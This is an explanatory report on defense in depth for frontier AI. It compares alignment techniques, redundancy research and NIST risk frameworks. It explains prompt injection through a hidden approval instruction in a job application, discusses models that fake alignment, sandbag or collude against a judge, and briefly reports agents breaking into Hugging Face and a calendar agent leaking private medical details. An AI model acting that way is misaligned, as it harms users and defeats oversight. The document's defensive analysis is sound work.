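Ordinary product reviews report how many attacks each product detects but not whether two products miss the same ones. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (2014), Boggs, Du and Stolfo measured this overlap for attacks in which a web page infects the computer of anyone who visits it. They took links from a stream of about a million spam emails a day and opened them on deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. For each infection they kept the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the malicious file. They could then test the same attack against very different products, including a spam filter, lists of dangerous websites, a network intrusion detector and about 40 antivirus engines.

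In five and a half weeks they recorded 1,463 infections, which they sorted into 36 groups of similar attacks. A product got credit for a group only if it detected every attack in it. On average, two products overlapped only slightly more than independent ones would have, and some pairs overlapped less. The best antivirus program detected 29 of the 36 groups, and the best website list detected 22. Together they detected 33, almost exactly what the product rule predicts. The spam filter detected the other three.

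This result is much more encouraging than the 1986 experiment, but the two are hard to compare. The student programs failed so rarely that a few shared faults could multiply their joint failures by ten. The security products failed often, and a test with only 36 groups of attacks could not have revealed a rare shared weakness.

The attackers were also unsophisticated. They sent the same spam to everyone and mostly used well-known methods. Boggs and colleagues expected spam filters and website lists to start failing against attackers who write to a particular victim and set up a new web address for the purpose. Such attackers look for whatever all the layers miss, which makes the layers more likely to fail together. New attacks are hard to detect in any case. The products detected an average of 11.3 of the 36 groups on their first scan, and 27.3 after weeks of updates.

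### Overlap among AI alignment techniques

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier dedicated study of which AI alignment techniques fail in the same circumstances. They assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities, AI systems that pretend to share human goals during training, and AI systems that collude with one another.

Several of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a variant called AI feedback, another AI system does the rating. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization to be vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human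 feedback to five of them. For instance, all three work badly when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If this is right, a company that combined the three techniques might get little more protection than from one.

Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising pair. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and change it. An AI system that hides its aims could fool representation engineering, but a debate might expose it. Two debaters could also collude against the judge, which is not a risk with representation engineering.

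Only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalization from training, threatens both techniques in this pair. For example, a model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. This condition also threatens every other technique in the comparison except Scientist AI, a proposed type of system that would answer questions without pursuing its own goals. Companies might not want such a system because it would probably be less capable than the models they build now.

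These are judgments, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their text and summary table are inconsistent about some of the weaknesses of one technique, in which a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI systems. Counting shared conditions is also a poor substitute for measuring correlation, because two techniques that share five very unlikely conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition. The comparison leaves out monitoring and other ways to limit the harm a badly behaved model can do, which Dung and Mai expect to add a different kind of protection.

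Researchers have since begun to measure overlap among safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested seven such safeguards on one model. Every measurable pair tended to fail on the same attacks, but almost all of this overlap disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on two detectors that seemed especially likely to share a flaw because they read the internal activity of the same model. They failed together more than any other pair, but only slightly more than the baseline.

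This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. It also suggests that a safeguard built on a new principle may add little protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the existing layers, and that a company should choose its next layer by testing candidates on the attacks those layers miss.

### When an extra layer does harm

An added layer can also make a system less safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex, which can lead to new kinds of accident. The risk is greatest where parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

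Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this argument about redundancy compelling but reject Perrow's conclusion that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, because they think he overlooked other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, simplify a design, or separate its parts so that trouble cannot spread. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. A lifeboat is an extra layer too, but it has few connections to the rest of the ship and is unlikely to cause a sinking.

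People may also take less care when they know that others are on guard. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that adding guards could reduce security, because a new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, each guard might leave the work to the others, and an organization that felt safer might take greater risks.

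To illustrate how guards might leave the work to one another, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two together are 84 percent effective, five are only 56 percent effective, and six provide no protection.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse comes from subtracting a fixed amount each time. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force reaches about 92 percent effectiveness with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5 percent, the force soon becomes almost fully effective and stays that way. Bunn also thought that more guards could make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a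 larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that one traitor cannot act alone.

Other responses to Sagan were mixed. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy in this sense of little relevance to nuclear security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Traitors could make extra guards counterproductive, and guards who relied on one another wasted effort and made the problem of traitors worse. The third mechanism, overconfidence, did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows what could happen under its assumptions, but no public data existed on how strong these effects are among real guards.

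The company's three programs give a sense of how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of an added layer. Two independent programs that each miss 10 percent of attempts together miss 1 percent. Adding a third reduces protection only if staff then neglect the first two so much that each misses more than about 32 percent. There is much less room for neglect if some attacks are hard for every layer to stop. In that case, two programs together miss 6.8 percent of attempts and three miss 5.5 percent. The third program's benefit disappears if neglect causes the first two to each miss 91 percent of skilled attempts instead of 82 percent.

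Bunn suggested studying how the number of guards at nuclear sites affects the outcome of mock attacks, which American sites already held using equipment similar to laser tag. A company could similarly attack its own safeguards before and after adding a layer.

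## Is cybersecurity a good model for managing AI risk?

Testing safeguards against the same attacks can show a company where they overlap, but not what kinds of protection nobody thought to add. A 2023 report by Ee and colleagues adapts three cybersecurity approaches to frontier AI to help developers and policymakers find such gaps. In the functional approach, an organization lists the kinds of work it must do, such as governing, detecting and responding, and checks that somebody does each one. The lifecycle approach assigns safety work to every stage of a model's development and use. In the threat-based approach, defenders catalog and prepare for the methods that attackers use or might use.

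Ee and colleagues recommend using all three approaches because each has blind spots. A catalog of known attacks does little against an unfamiliar one, but strict access rules and good monitoring might still limit the damage. They put breadth before depth because a developer needs to know which kinds of protection matter most before it can sensibly add several independent safeguards for each. They suggest starting with the functional approach, for which NIST had already published a detailed AI framework. They tested the functional and lifecycle frameworks by comparing them with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The gaps they found in the commitments included monitoring after release and plans for responding to incidents.

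### Reactors, networks and AI models

Nuclear engineers have codified defense in depth more fully than anyone else. Ee and colleagues think the general principles of their version are useful for AI but doubt that the specific measures carry over. Part of their case comes from *Safety III* (2020), in which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson points out that the nuclear industry relied until recently on a few reactor designs, built up long experience with them and was slow to adopt new technology such as digital controls. Reactor accidents also tend to follow a known path, in which the core melts and radioactive material then escapes, so engineers can put a barrier at each step. If something goes wrong, operators can shut the reactor down.

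Shutting down is not always enough. The three running reactors at Fukushima shut down and then melted for lack of cooling. Many industries don't even have that option, since an airliner, for example, cannot stop in midair. According to Leveson, aircraft designers therefore concentrate on systems that tolerate faults, and they change designs slowly. Accident rates have fallen since the 1970s despite a large increase in flights. AI has a similar problem once people depend on it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but a hospital that uses the model to schedule operations would then lose it during the working day. AI developers have not adopted aviation's slow pace of design change.

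Software also fails differently from hardware. Pumps wear out at rates that engineers can measure, so a spare pump is worth having. A spare copy of a program has the same bugs as the original and will fail on the same input. Ee and colleagues conclude that duplicating equipment is less useful for AI, and that the chance that a safeguard will fail is harder to estimate.

They see three closer similarities between AI and cybersecurity. The first is that both change quickly. Network defenders used to rely on a strong outer boundary, until cloud computing, personal devices and remote work made it hard to say where a network ended. Many then moved to "zero trust", in which the system checks each request wherever it comes from. In AI, the leading system of 2016 was AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared only a year later.

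New weaknesses also keep turning up in both fields. When Ee and colleagues wrote their paper, people were reporting roughly 20,000 new vulnerabilities a year in common software, and researchers had just found ways to generate jailbreaks automatically.

The third similarity is that both cybersecurity and AI face deliberate attacks, unlike natural hazards such as earthquakes. In the SolarWinds attack, Russia-linked hackers used a software provider's update process to infect 18,000 companies. Amateurs can do damage too. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce highly offensive posts within 24 hours of its launch.

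| | Nuclear reactors | Computer networks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Few, slow to change | Many, quick to change | Many, quick to change |
| Paths to failure | Mostly known | Many, with new ones found constantly | Many, some still unknown |
| Main source of trouble | Breakdowns, mistakes and natural hazards | Attackers and mistakes | Attackers, mistakes and possibly the model itself |
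| Emergency fallback | Shut down and keep cooling | Disconnect and restore from backups | Switch off the model, if the developer still controls it |
| Repairing a flaw | Modify the plant | Usually install a patch | Retrain or restrict the model, often with partial success |

Cybersecurity faces problems similar to those in managing AI risk, but it may not have solved them. Its practitioners have never agreed on one version of defense in depth. Ee and colleagues see this as a reasonable response to changing threats, but it could also be a sign of failure. Both explanations are plausible, and similarities between the two fields cannot show which is right. That would take evidence on how often organizations suffer breaches under different frameworks.

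### Flaws without a patch

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software bug by changing the faulty lines of code, but a language model has no such lines to change. A model retrained to refuse a request may still answer the same request when it is reworded.

The clearest example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, the attacker types a command in SQL, a language for controlling databases, into a web form meant for a name or address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. After a decade of breaches, such attacks are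 now rare on websites.

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, an applicant can hide text in their application telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, or mark which text is data. These measures make the attack harder, but David C thinks the attack may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

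AI developers can't rely on permanent fixes, one of cybersecurity's best tools, but they can still use its methods for containing damage. Security engineers have long worried about the "confused deputy", a program with special powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. David C advises developers to assume that a language model can always be confused, and to limit what it can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should have no more power than a stranger. Logs of failed actions may also expose an attacker who is still refining a method. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. Flaws in a model may remain for as long as people use it, which is a reason to have more layers of defense.

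Containment fails if the developer no longer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone who downloads them can run their own copy without the developer's filters. The developer cannot repair, monitor or recall that copy. In the earlier example of a company with three programs guarding its model, an attacker could avoid all three if the company published the weights.

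Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, since many owners never install a patch. Stolen data is a closer parallel, because the victim can't be sure of getting every copy back. Security teams put most of their effort into preventing theft, and after a theft they make the data less useful, for instance by changing stolen passwords. For open models, the equivalents are testing before release and protecting likely targets afterwards. Both are worth doing, but neither can recall a model that has already been released.

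### Harms without an outside attacker

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then a safety specialist at the security firm Trail of Bits, says that asking who might attack, as cybersecurity teams do first, is often the wrong place to start. She argues that threat modeling was designed for security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and is a poor way to find the harms a model might cause. Preventing those harms is the job of safety, which protects people and their surroundings from the system.

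*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to add an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. No attacker was involved, and the agent did the job it was given, but it revealed private medical information.

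The comparison with cybersecurity offers almost no help with unemployment and loss of public trust, which resemble cyberattacks even less. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that the threat-based approach covers only adversaries. The functional approach is broader, and a company could use it to track its products' effects on jobs. But the company could do little about those effects, because unemployment benefits and retraining are mostly government responsibilities.

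The cybersecurity approach works better for an AI model that acts against its operator's intentions. Ee and colleagues list goal-directed AI systems among the possible attackers, along with governments and other groups. A company can treat such a model much as it would treat an employee who might be a spy, by restricting access, keeping records and requiring a second person's approval for dangerous actions.

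*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods for estimating cybercrime risk don't work for the risk of losing control of AI. Analysts can divide a cybercrime attack into standard steps and use decades of data to estimate the chance of each. Loss of control has no accepted list of steps, no catastrophic cases to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave.

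### Leveson's criticism of barriers

Engineers usually picture an accident as a chain of failures and add barriers to break the chain. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that in complex systems an accident can happen even when every barrier works as designed. This objection applies to both nuclear safety and cybersecurity.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst pellets in a reactor, and they warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that the liquid and the pellets could not react because earlier tests had shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. They reacted, and gas began to build up. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, so an automatic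 protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas in the system. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

The protection system worked as its designers intended, but this left the gas with no way out. The operators made things worse by adding heat, but they had no training in starting up the plant, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

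Notes from a 2016 course on MIT OpenCourseWare criticize the Swiss cheese model on related grounds, including that it ignores common causes and treats accidents as random coincidences. These criticisms of the model are fair, but they apply less to the people who use it. Reason wrote about bad decisions that lie dormant for years, which fits the untested pellets well. Nuclear engineers made independence a central principle because they worried about common causes. Leveson herself wants to extend the older methods, not discard them. Her example is still a serious warning to anyone who judges safety by counting layers, because in Moerdijk one layer defeated another by working as intended.

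### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A person or machine gives commands to some process and receives information about it in return. Accidents happen when the commands are wrong, late or missing, often because the information was. Her method for finding such problems in advance, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
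2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
3. Look for commands that would be dangerous if someone gave them, failed to give them, or gave them at the wrong time.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

Doshi and colleagues adapted this to the calendar agent. They listed the people affected and what each would want, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for colleagues. They derived two rules from the possible losses: an email must not contain details that should be kept from its recipient, and every change to an event must trigger an email to everyone attending. Software outside the model would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the model following them. The researchers described the system in Alloy, a program that searches through possible sequences of events up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks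 in the system without the rules but found none after they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a stronger kind of assurance than a filter's test score, but it depends on someone correctly labeling what is private, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to frontier AI in June 2026. They used public documents to reconstruct a typical AI company whose engineers work with a coding agent. In their control structure, a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, both of which can change the company's code. One dangerous state occurs when the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. Another danger is that an order to stop the agent comes after the harm has begun. This can happen because an approval takes time or a warning sits in a queue, even when every person and program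 is working as intended.

Such delays are plausible, since Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their agents' work sessions after they end. A warning might therefore arrive when the new code is already in use. A company following the functional approach could truthfully record that it monitors its agents, but STPA would lead it to check whether the monitoring is fast enough to be useful.

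Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one of which looks for missing responsibilities in written plans. Using it, they found that published frameworks name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. Companies may have such a person without naming them in the framework.

The other method looks for problems that build up through ordinary work. In the reconstructed company, the same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring system. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions to save time, switch off alerts that never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the codebase grows. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would weaken every layer, and testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the common cause. A new model could create a similar gap immediately if the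 monitoring system was still set up for the old one.

These are possibilities to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal company data, did not rank the dangers, and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Other analysts might have drawn the control structure differently. The method for studying gradual change assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it would be poorly suited to studying a scheming model. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry.

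### Khlaaf's criticism of borrowed terms

AI companies use many terms from safety engineering, but Khlaaf argues that they do so without adopting the discipline that goes with them. Readers who recognize a term may assume that the usual checks have been done. In cybersecurity, for example, a red-team exercise is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one. In AI, "red teaming" usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that developers can adjust it, which may be useful but is a different test.

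The meaning of "safety" has changed in AI research, where it often refers to alignment, or making a system do what people intend. To a safety engineer, the intention also needs checking, because a system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hurt someone, as happened in Moerdijk.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the case more sharply about safety cases, the arguments that a product's risk stays below a set limit. In other industries, the public and its representatives decide on that limit first. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped develop this approach in the 1960s and 1970s, thought that in a democracy the experts' job ended with measuring the risk. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, refers to a robustness target based on a safety case. Khlaaf and West object that this reverses the order and lets the company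 decide how much danger other people should accept.

The gap in rigor can be large. Khlaaf and West cite a scale that engineers use for safety functions. At the lowest level, a function may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01 percent. A filter that misses 10 percent of harmful requests would barely qualify for the lowest level. Even that comparison overstates the filter's reliability, because attackers will look for the requests it misses.

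Khlaaf proposes assessing an AI system for a defined use under defined conditions. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets, and aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. She would require a separate assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. This approach suits a hospital or an army deciding whether to adopt a model. It helps less against deliberate misuse, because criminals will not stay within the intended uses. Khlaaf also admits that engineers cannot yet calculate failure rates for AI models as they can for simpler equipment. A strict numerical limit might therefore rule out many uses, which may be the right result for weapons and power plants.

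Khlaaf and West also dismiss much of the concern about AI systems acting on their own as speculation. They took that position in April 2025, and it became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But their complaint about terms does not depend on that position. Khlaaf would keep threat modeling as one part of a wider safety assessment, in which cybersecurity would deal with attackers and methods designed to find other harms would cover the rest.

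## How have NIST's risk frameworks been adapted to frontier AI?

NIST publishes two voluntary frameworks that take the functional approach. The Cybersecurity Framework covers protecting an organization's computers and data. The AI Risk Management Framework covers harm from AI systems, including harms that involve no attacker, which Khlaaf says security methods tend to miss. NIST wrote both for organizations of every kind, so applying them to frontier AI takes extra work. Researchers have done some of that work, and NIST has begun more.

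### From functions to outcomes

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework divides security work into six functions. At a company that keeps the weights of an unreleased model on its own servers, Govern covers deciding how much risk of theft to accept and who is responsible for it. Identify covers listing every machine that holds a copy of the weights and looking for weak points. Protect covers safeguards such as limits on who can copy the files. Detect covers looking for signs of a break-in, such as a very large transfer at three in the morning. Respond covers stopping the theft and telling the people it affects, and Recover covers getting back to normal, for instance by rebuilding the servers from clean copies. The framework originally had only the last five functions, and NIST added Govern in version 2.0, finalized in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook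 Revision* (2026).

The framework divides each function into categories and each category into outcomes, because nobody can check whether a company "protects" its systems in general. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), covers all 106 outcomes. One category under Protect deals with identity and access. To achieve its fifth outcome, PR.AA-05, an organization must write its access permissions into a policy, enforce them and review them. The permissions must follow least privilege, which means each user gets only the access a task needs, and separation of duties, which means no one person can carry out a sensitive action alone. An auditor can check much of this by comparing what an employee can open with what her job requires.

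The AI Risk Management Framework has a similar structure. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it in January 2023 after 18 months of drafting and public comment. It has four functions. Govern means building an organization in which people take risks seriously and know their responsibilities. Map means working out what an AI system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means assessing or tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding which matter most and acting on them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the functions as iterative, so a company that finds a new risk during testing goes back to Map.

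Several outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework concern risks that are hard to assess or foresee. Measure 3.2 calls for other ways to track risks that are hard to assess with existing techniques, so a company should not drop a risk from its list because it cannot quantify it. Manage 2.3 requires a procedure for responding to previously unknown risks. Under Manage 2.4, the organization must have a working way to switch off a system that stops behaving as intended, and must have assigned responsibility for doing so.

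Under the framework, an organization should also safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, until it can manage the risk. But the organization decides what counts as unacceptable, and nothing compels it to stop.

NIST's AI framework covers more than safety and security. NIST also considers a trustworthy AI system to be one that is accurate, accountable, explainable and fair, and that protects private data. A company worried about catastrophic misuse therefore has to find the relevant outcomes among many others. NIST and its partners deal with this problem by writing profiles, which adapt a general framework to one industry or technology. The Cybersecurity Framework has profiles for manufacturing and for elections, and the election profile starts from tasks such as processing voter registrations. In July 2024 NIST published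 a profile of the AI framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, this profile has twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions. NIST is now revising the AI framework.

### A procedure for adding depth

A list of outcomes gives a company breadth. Ee and colleagues propose three steps for getting from there to defense in depth:

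1. Adopt a full list of the kinds of protection needed, such as the outcomes in the AI Risk Management Framework.
2. Choose the most important ones.
3. Put several independent measures behind each of those.

One outcome in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Map 1.1, calls for an organization to understand and document what its system is for, who will use it and where, which laws apply, and what good or harm could result. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have extended this outcome to cover foreseeable misuse of general-purpose models.

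Suppose a company is preparing to release a model that is good at biology. Map 1.1 is on its list after the first step and stays there after the second, because the company is unlikely to build a safeguard against a misuse that nobody thought of. At the third step, Ee and colleagues would have the company use several techniques, rather than hold one brainstorming meeting as a less careful company might. They take three from a review by Koessler and Schuett. In scenario analysis, a team writes out how events might unfold, such as a student with bad intentions asking for help with a failed experiment. With a risk taxonomy, the team goes through a ready-made list of harms and considers whether the model could contribute to each. With a fishbone diagram, the team starts from a harm, such as the release of a pathogen, and traces its possible causes backward along branching lines.

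The company can then add depth by giving the same job to separate teams and having another group attack the results. Ee and colleagues want more of this work as models become more dangerous. They say that if adequate measures don't exist, the company may have to delay the release until it has developed them.

Separate teams may still overlook the same things. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately but made some of the same mistakes, and AI safety specialists who have read the same papers could easily do the same. A company can roughly estimate how many misuses are missing by comparing the teams' lists. Suppose one team finds 20 possible misuses, a second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of what the first team found. If the teams are independent, the second team probably found about 60 percent of all possible misuses, which puts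 the total at about 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing.

If both teams tend to overlook the same kind of misuse, the true total is higher than 25, and we can't tell from the calculation how much higher. A virologist or a fraud investigator may therefore contribute more than a third team of AI researchers would.

The depth gained by having more teams work on Map 1.1 is also limited because their findings usually go to the same few executives, who decide whether to release the model. If those executives ignore the findings, the extra teams add no protection.

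### The Berkeley profile

For the second step, Ee and colleagues took their priorities from a 2023 draft by UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The center published version 1.1 in January 2025 as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The profile is mainly for companies that develop the largest general-purpose models. It contains guidance on the AI framework's outcomes and identifies nine steps as the minimum.

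| What the developer should do | Outcome in NIST's AI framework |
|---|---|
| Check the other eight steps before deciding to go ahead with a major stage of development or release | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that it is better placed to do than other companies | Govern 2.1 |
| Set limits on the risk it will accept | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects | Map 1.1 |
| Work out whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe | Map 5.1 |
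| Have red teams look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks that nobody can measure yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Apply safeguards throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Report risks to customers, regulators and others | Govern 4.2 |

Govern 2.1 matters because a hospital that buys access to a model cannot inspect its training data or run large-scale tests on it, but the developer can. If each assumes the other has checked for a problem, neither will check for it. Under Map 5.1, developers look for correlated failures as well as ordinary misuse. If hundreds of banks and hospitals rely on one model, a single flaw could affect them all at once. That would be a common-cause failure across a whole society, and no hospital could discover it by testing its own systems.

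Khlaaf and West's objection to company safety cases could also be made against Map 1.5, because each organization determines its own risk tolerance. A developer could follow this step faithfully and still choose a limit that the public would reject.

Version 1.1 adds material on models that deliberately do badly in tests, models that deceive or manipulate people, and the protection of model weights. It also covers the possibility that developers will be unable to remove a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. The nine priorities, however, are almost the same as in the 2023 draft. This continuity is mild evidence for Ee and colleagues' argument that the functional approach would stay useful as the technology changed. The evidence is only mild because steps as general as "identify foreseeable misuses" would still apply after almost any change in the technology.

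The profile is more out of date on AI agents. Barrett and colleagues listed agents as a subject for future versions, which was reasonable in January 2025. Since then, companies have begun giving agents long tasks with little supervision, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, others have proposed a separate profile for agents.

Most of the nine steps are about finding risks, deciding which to accept and telling people about them. Only one covers safeguards. Barrett and colleagues give examples of safeguards, including independent audits, staged release and increasing a model's scale gradually, but a developer that wants a complete list needs a different kind of document.

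### From outcomes to controls

An outcome is a result an organization wants, and a control is something it does to achieve that result. PR.AA-05, the outcome on access permissions, can be achieved in many ways. NIST's catalog of controls, Special Publication 800-53, is more specific. It groups controls into families, including access control, incident response, personnel security and supply chain risk. Control AC-6, in the access control family, applies least privilege to users "or processes acting on behalf of users".

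Achieving one outcome usually takes several controls. NIST's comparison of the two documents, for example, links the outcome PR.AA-05 to AC-6 and eleven other controls. A company could restrict every account as AC-6 requires and still fall short of PR.AA-05 because one administrator can both request and approve a change.

An AI agent is a process acting on behalf of a user, so AC-6 already applies to it. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to fix a fault in an online store's checkout page. The agent needs to read and edit the code for that page and run some tests, but it doesn't need the payroll files, the customer database or the open internet. The company can give the agent its own account with only the necessary permissions, and close the account when the task ends. A tester can check whether the control works by logging in as the agent and trying to open the payroll files, which should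 be blocked.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to most employees, because the same agent may do bookkeeping and write software, and nobody may know in advance which files a long task will require. Permissions that are too broad offer little protection, but if they are too narrow, the agent gets stuck and impatient staff widen them, perhaps permanently. Megas and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need new access policies of their own because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways.

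No catalog like SP 800-53 existed for frontier AI in 2023. Ee and colleagues recommended that NIST or an industry body write one, covering safety as well as security. They expected it to help developers find measures they had not considered and let outsiders compare companies. In the meantime, developers could use SP 800-53 for ordinary computer security. Ee and colleagues pointed those facing skilled government hackers to SP 800-172, a stricter NIST publication.

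### NIST's control overlays

NIST has since started two projects that could fill part of this gap. Both recently changed names because an executive order of September 29, 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change does not limit the projects to superhuman systems.

The first project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, and in October 2026 became COSIS. An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls adjusted for a particular setting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five settings: using a generative assistant such as a chatbot, using a predictive model, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI.

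Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one overlay in January 2026. As of October 20, 2026, its project page listed no complete draft of any overlay. The outline covers predictive models, such as those a bank might use to flag suspicious payments. This setting is less relevant to frontier AI than the other four.

The overlay for developers matters most for frontier AI. NIST (2025) expects developers to benefit from a document that links the controls in SP 800-53 to two other NIST publications. One covers secure software development for AI, and the other, still a draft, covers preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The linking document was still pending in January 2026.

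The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so even a full set would not be the catalog that Ee and colleagues wanted. Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality, and planting false training data violates integrity. But if a customer persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the company's information may be as secure as before. The planned link to the guidance on misuse could narrow this gap, depending on how many practical measures the guidance contains.

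### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft of this Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It covers three areas. Secure is about protecting an organization's AI systems and the data and suppliers they depend on. Defend is about using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts to find the few that matter. Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails or to automate several stages of a break-in.

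The draft rates each of the 106 outcomes from 1 (highest priority) to 3 in each of three areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, and adds advice where AI makes a difference. Basic security training for staff is rated 1 in all three. Employees need to know how attackers can manipulate a model, analysts need to spot a model's false statements before acting on them, and everyone needs to recognize more persuasive scams. Management of access permissions (PR.AA-05) is rated 1 for Secure and Thwart and 2 for Defend. Control of physical access to buildings and machines is rated 3 for Secure and Thwart and 2 for Defend, where cameras with image recognition could help.

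In many places, NIST's only advice is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Its specialists therefore judge that much of the work of securing an AI system is the same as for any other system, and that special measures for AI will not make up for a company's neglect of the basics.

The draft is meant for any organization that uses AI, not just frontier developers, and its examples include restaurants that use AI to forecast demand. It covers only cybersecurity, so a frontier developer could use it to protect model weights and to give each agent a traceable identity, but not to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

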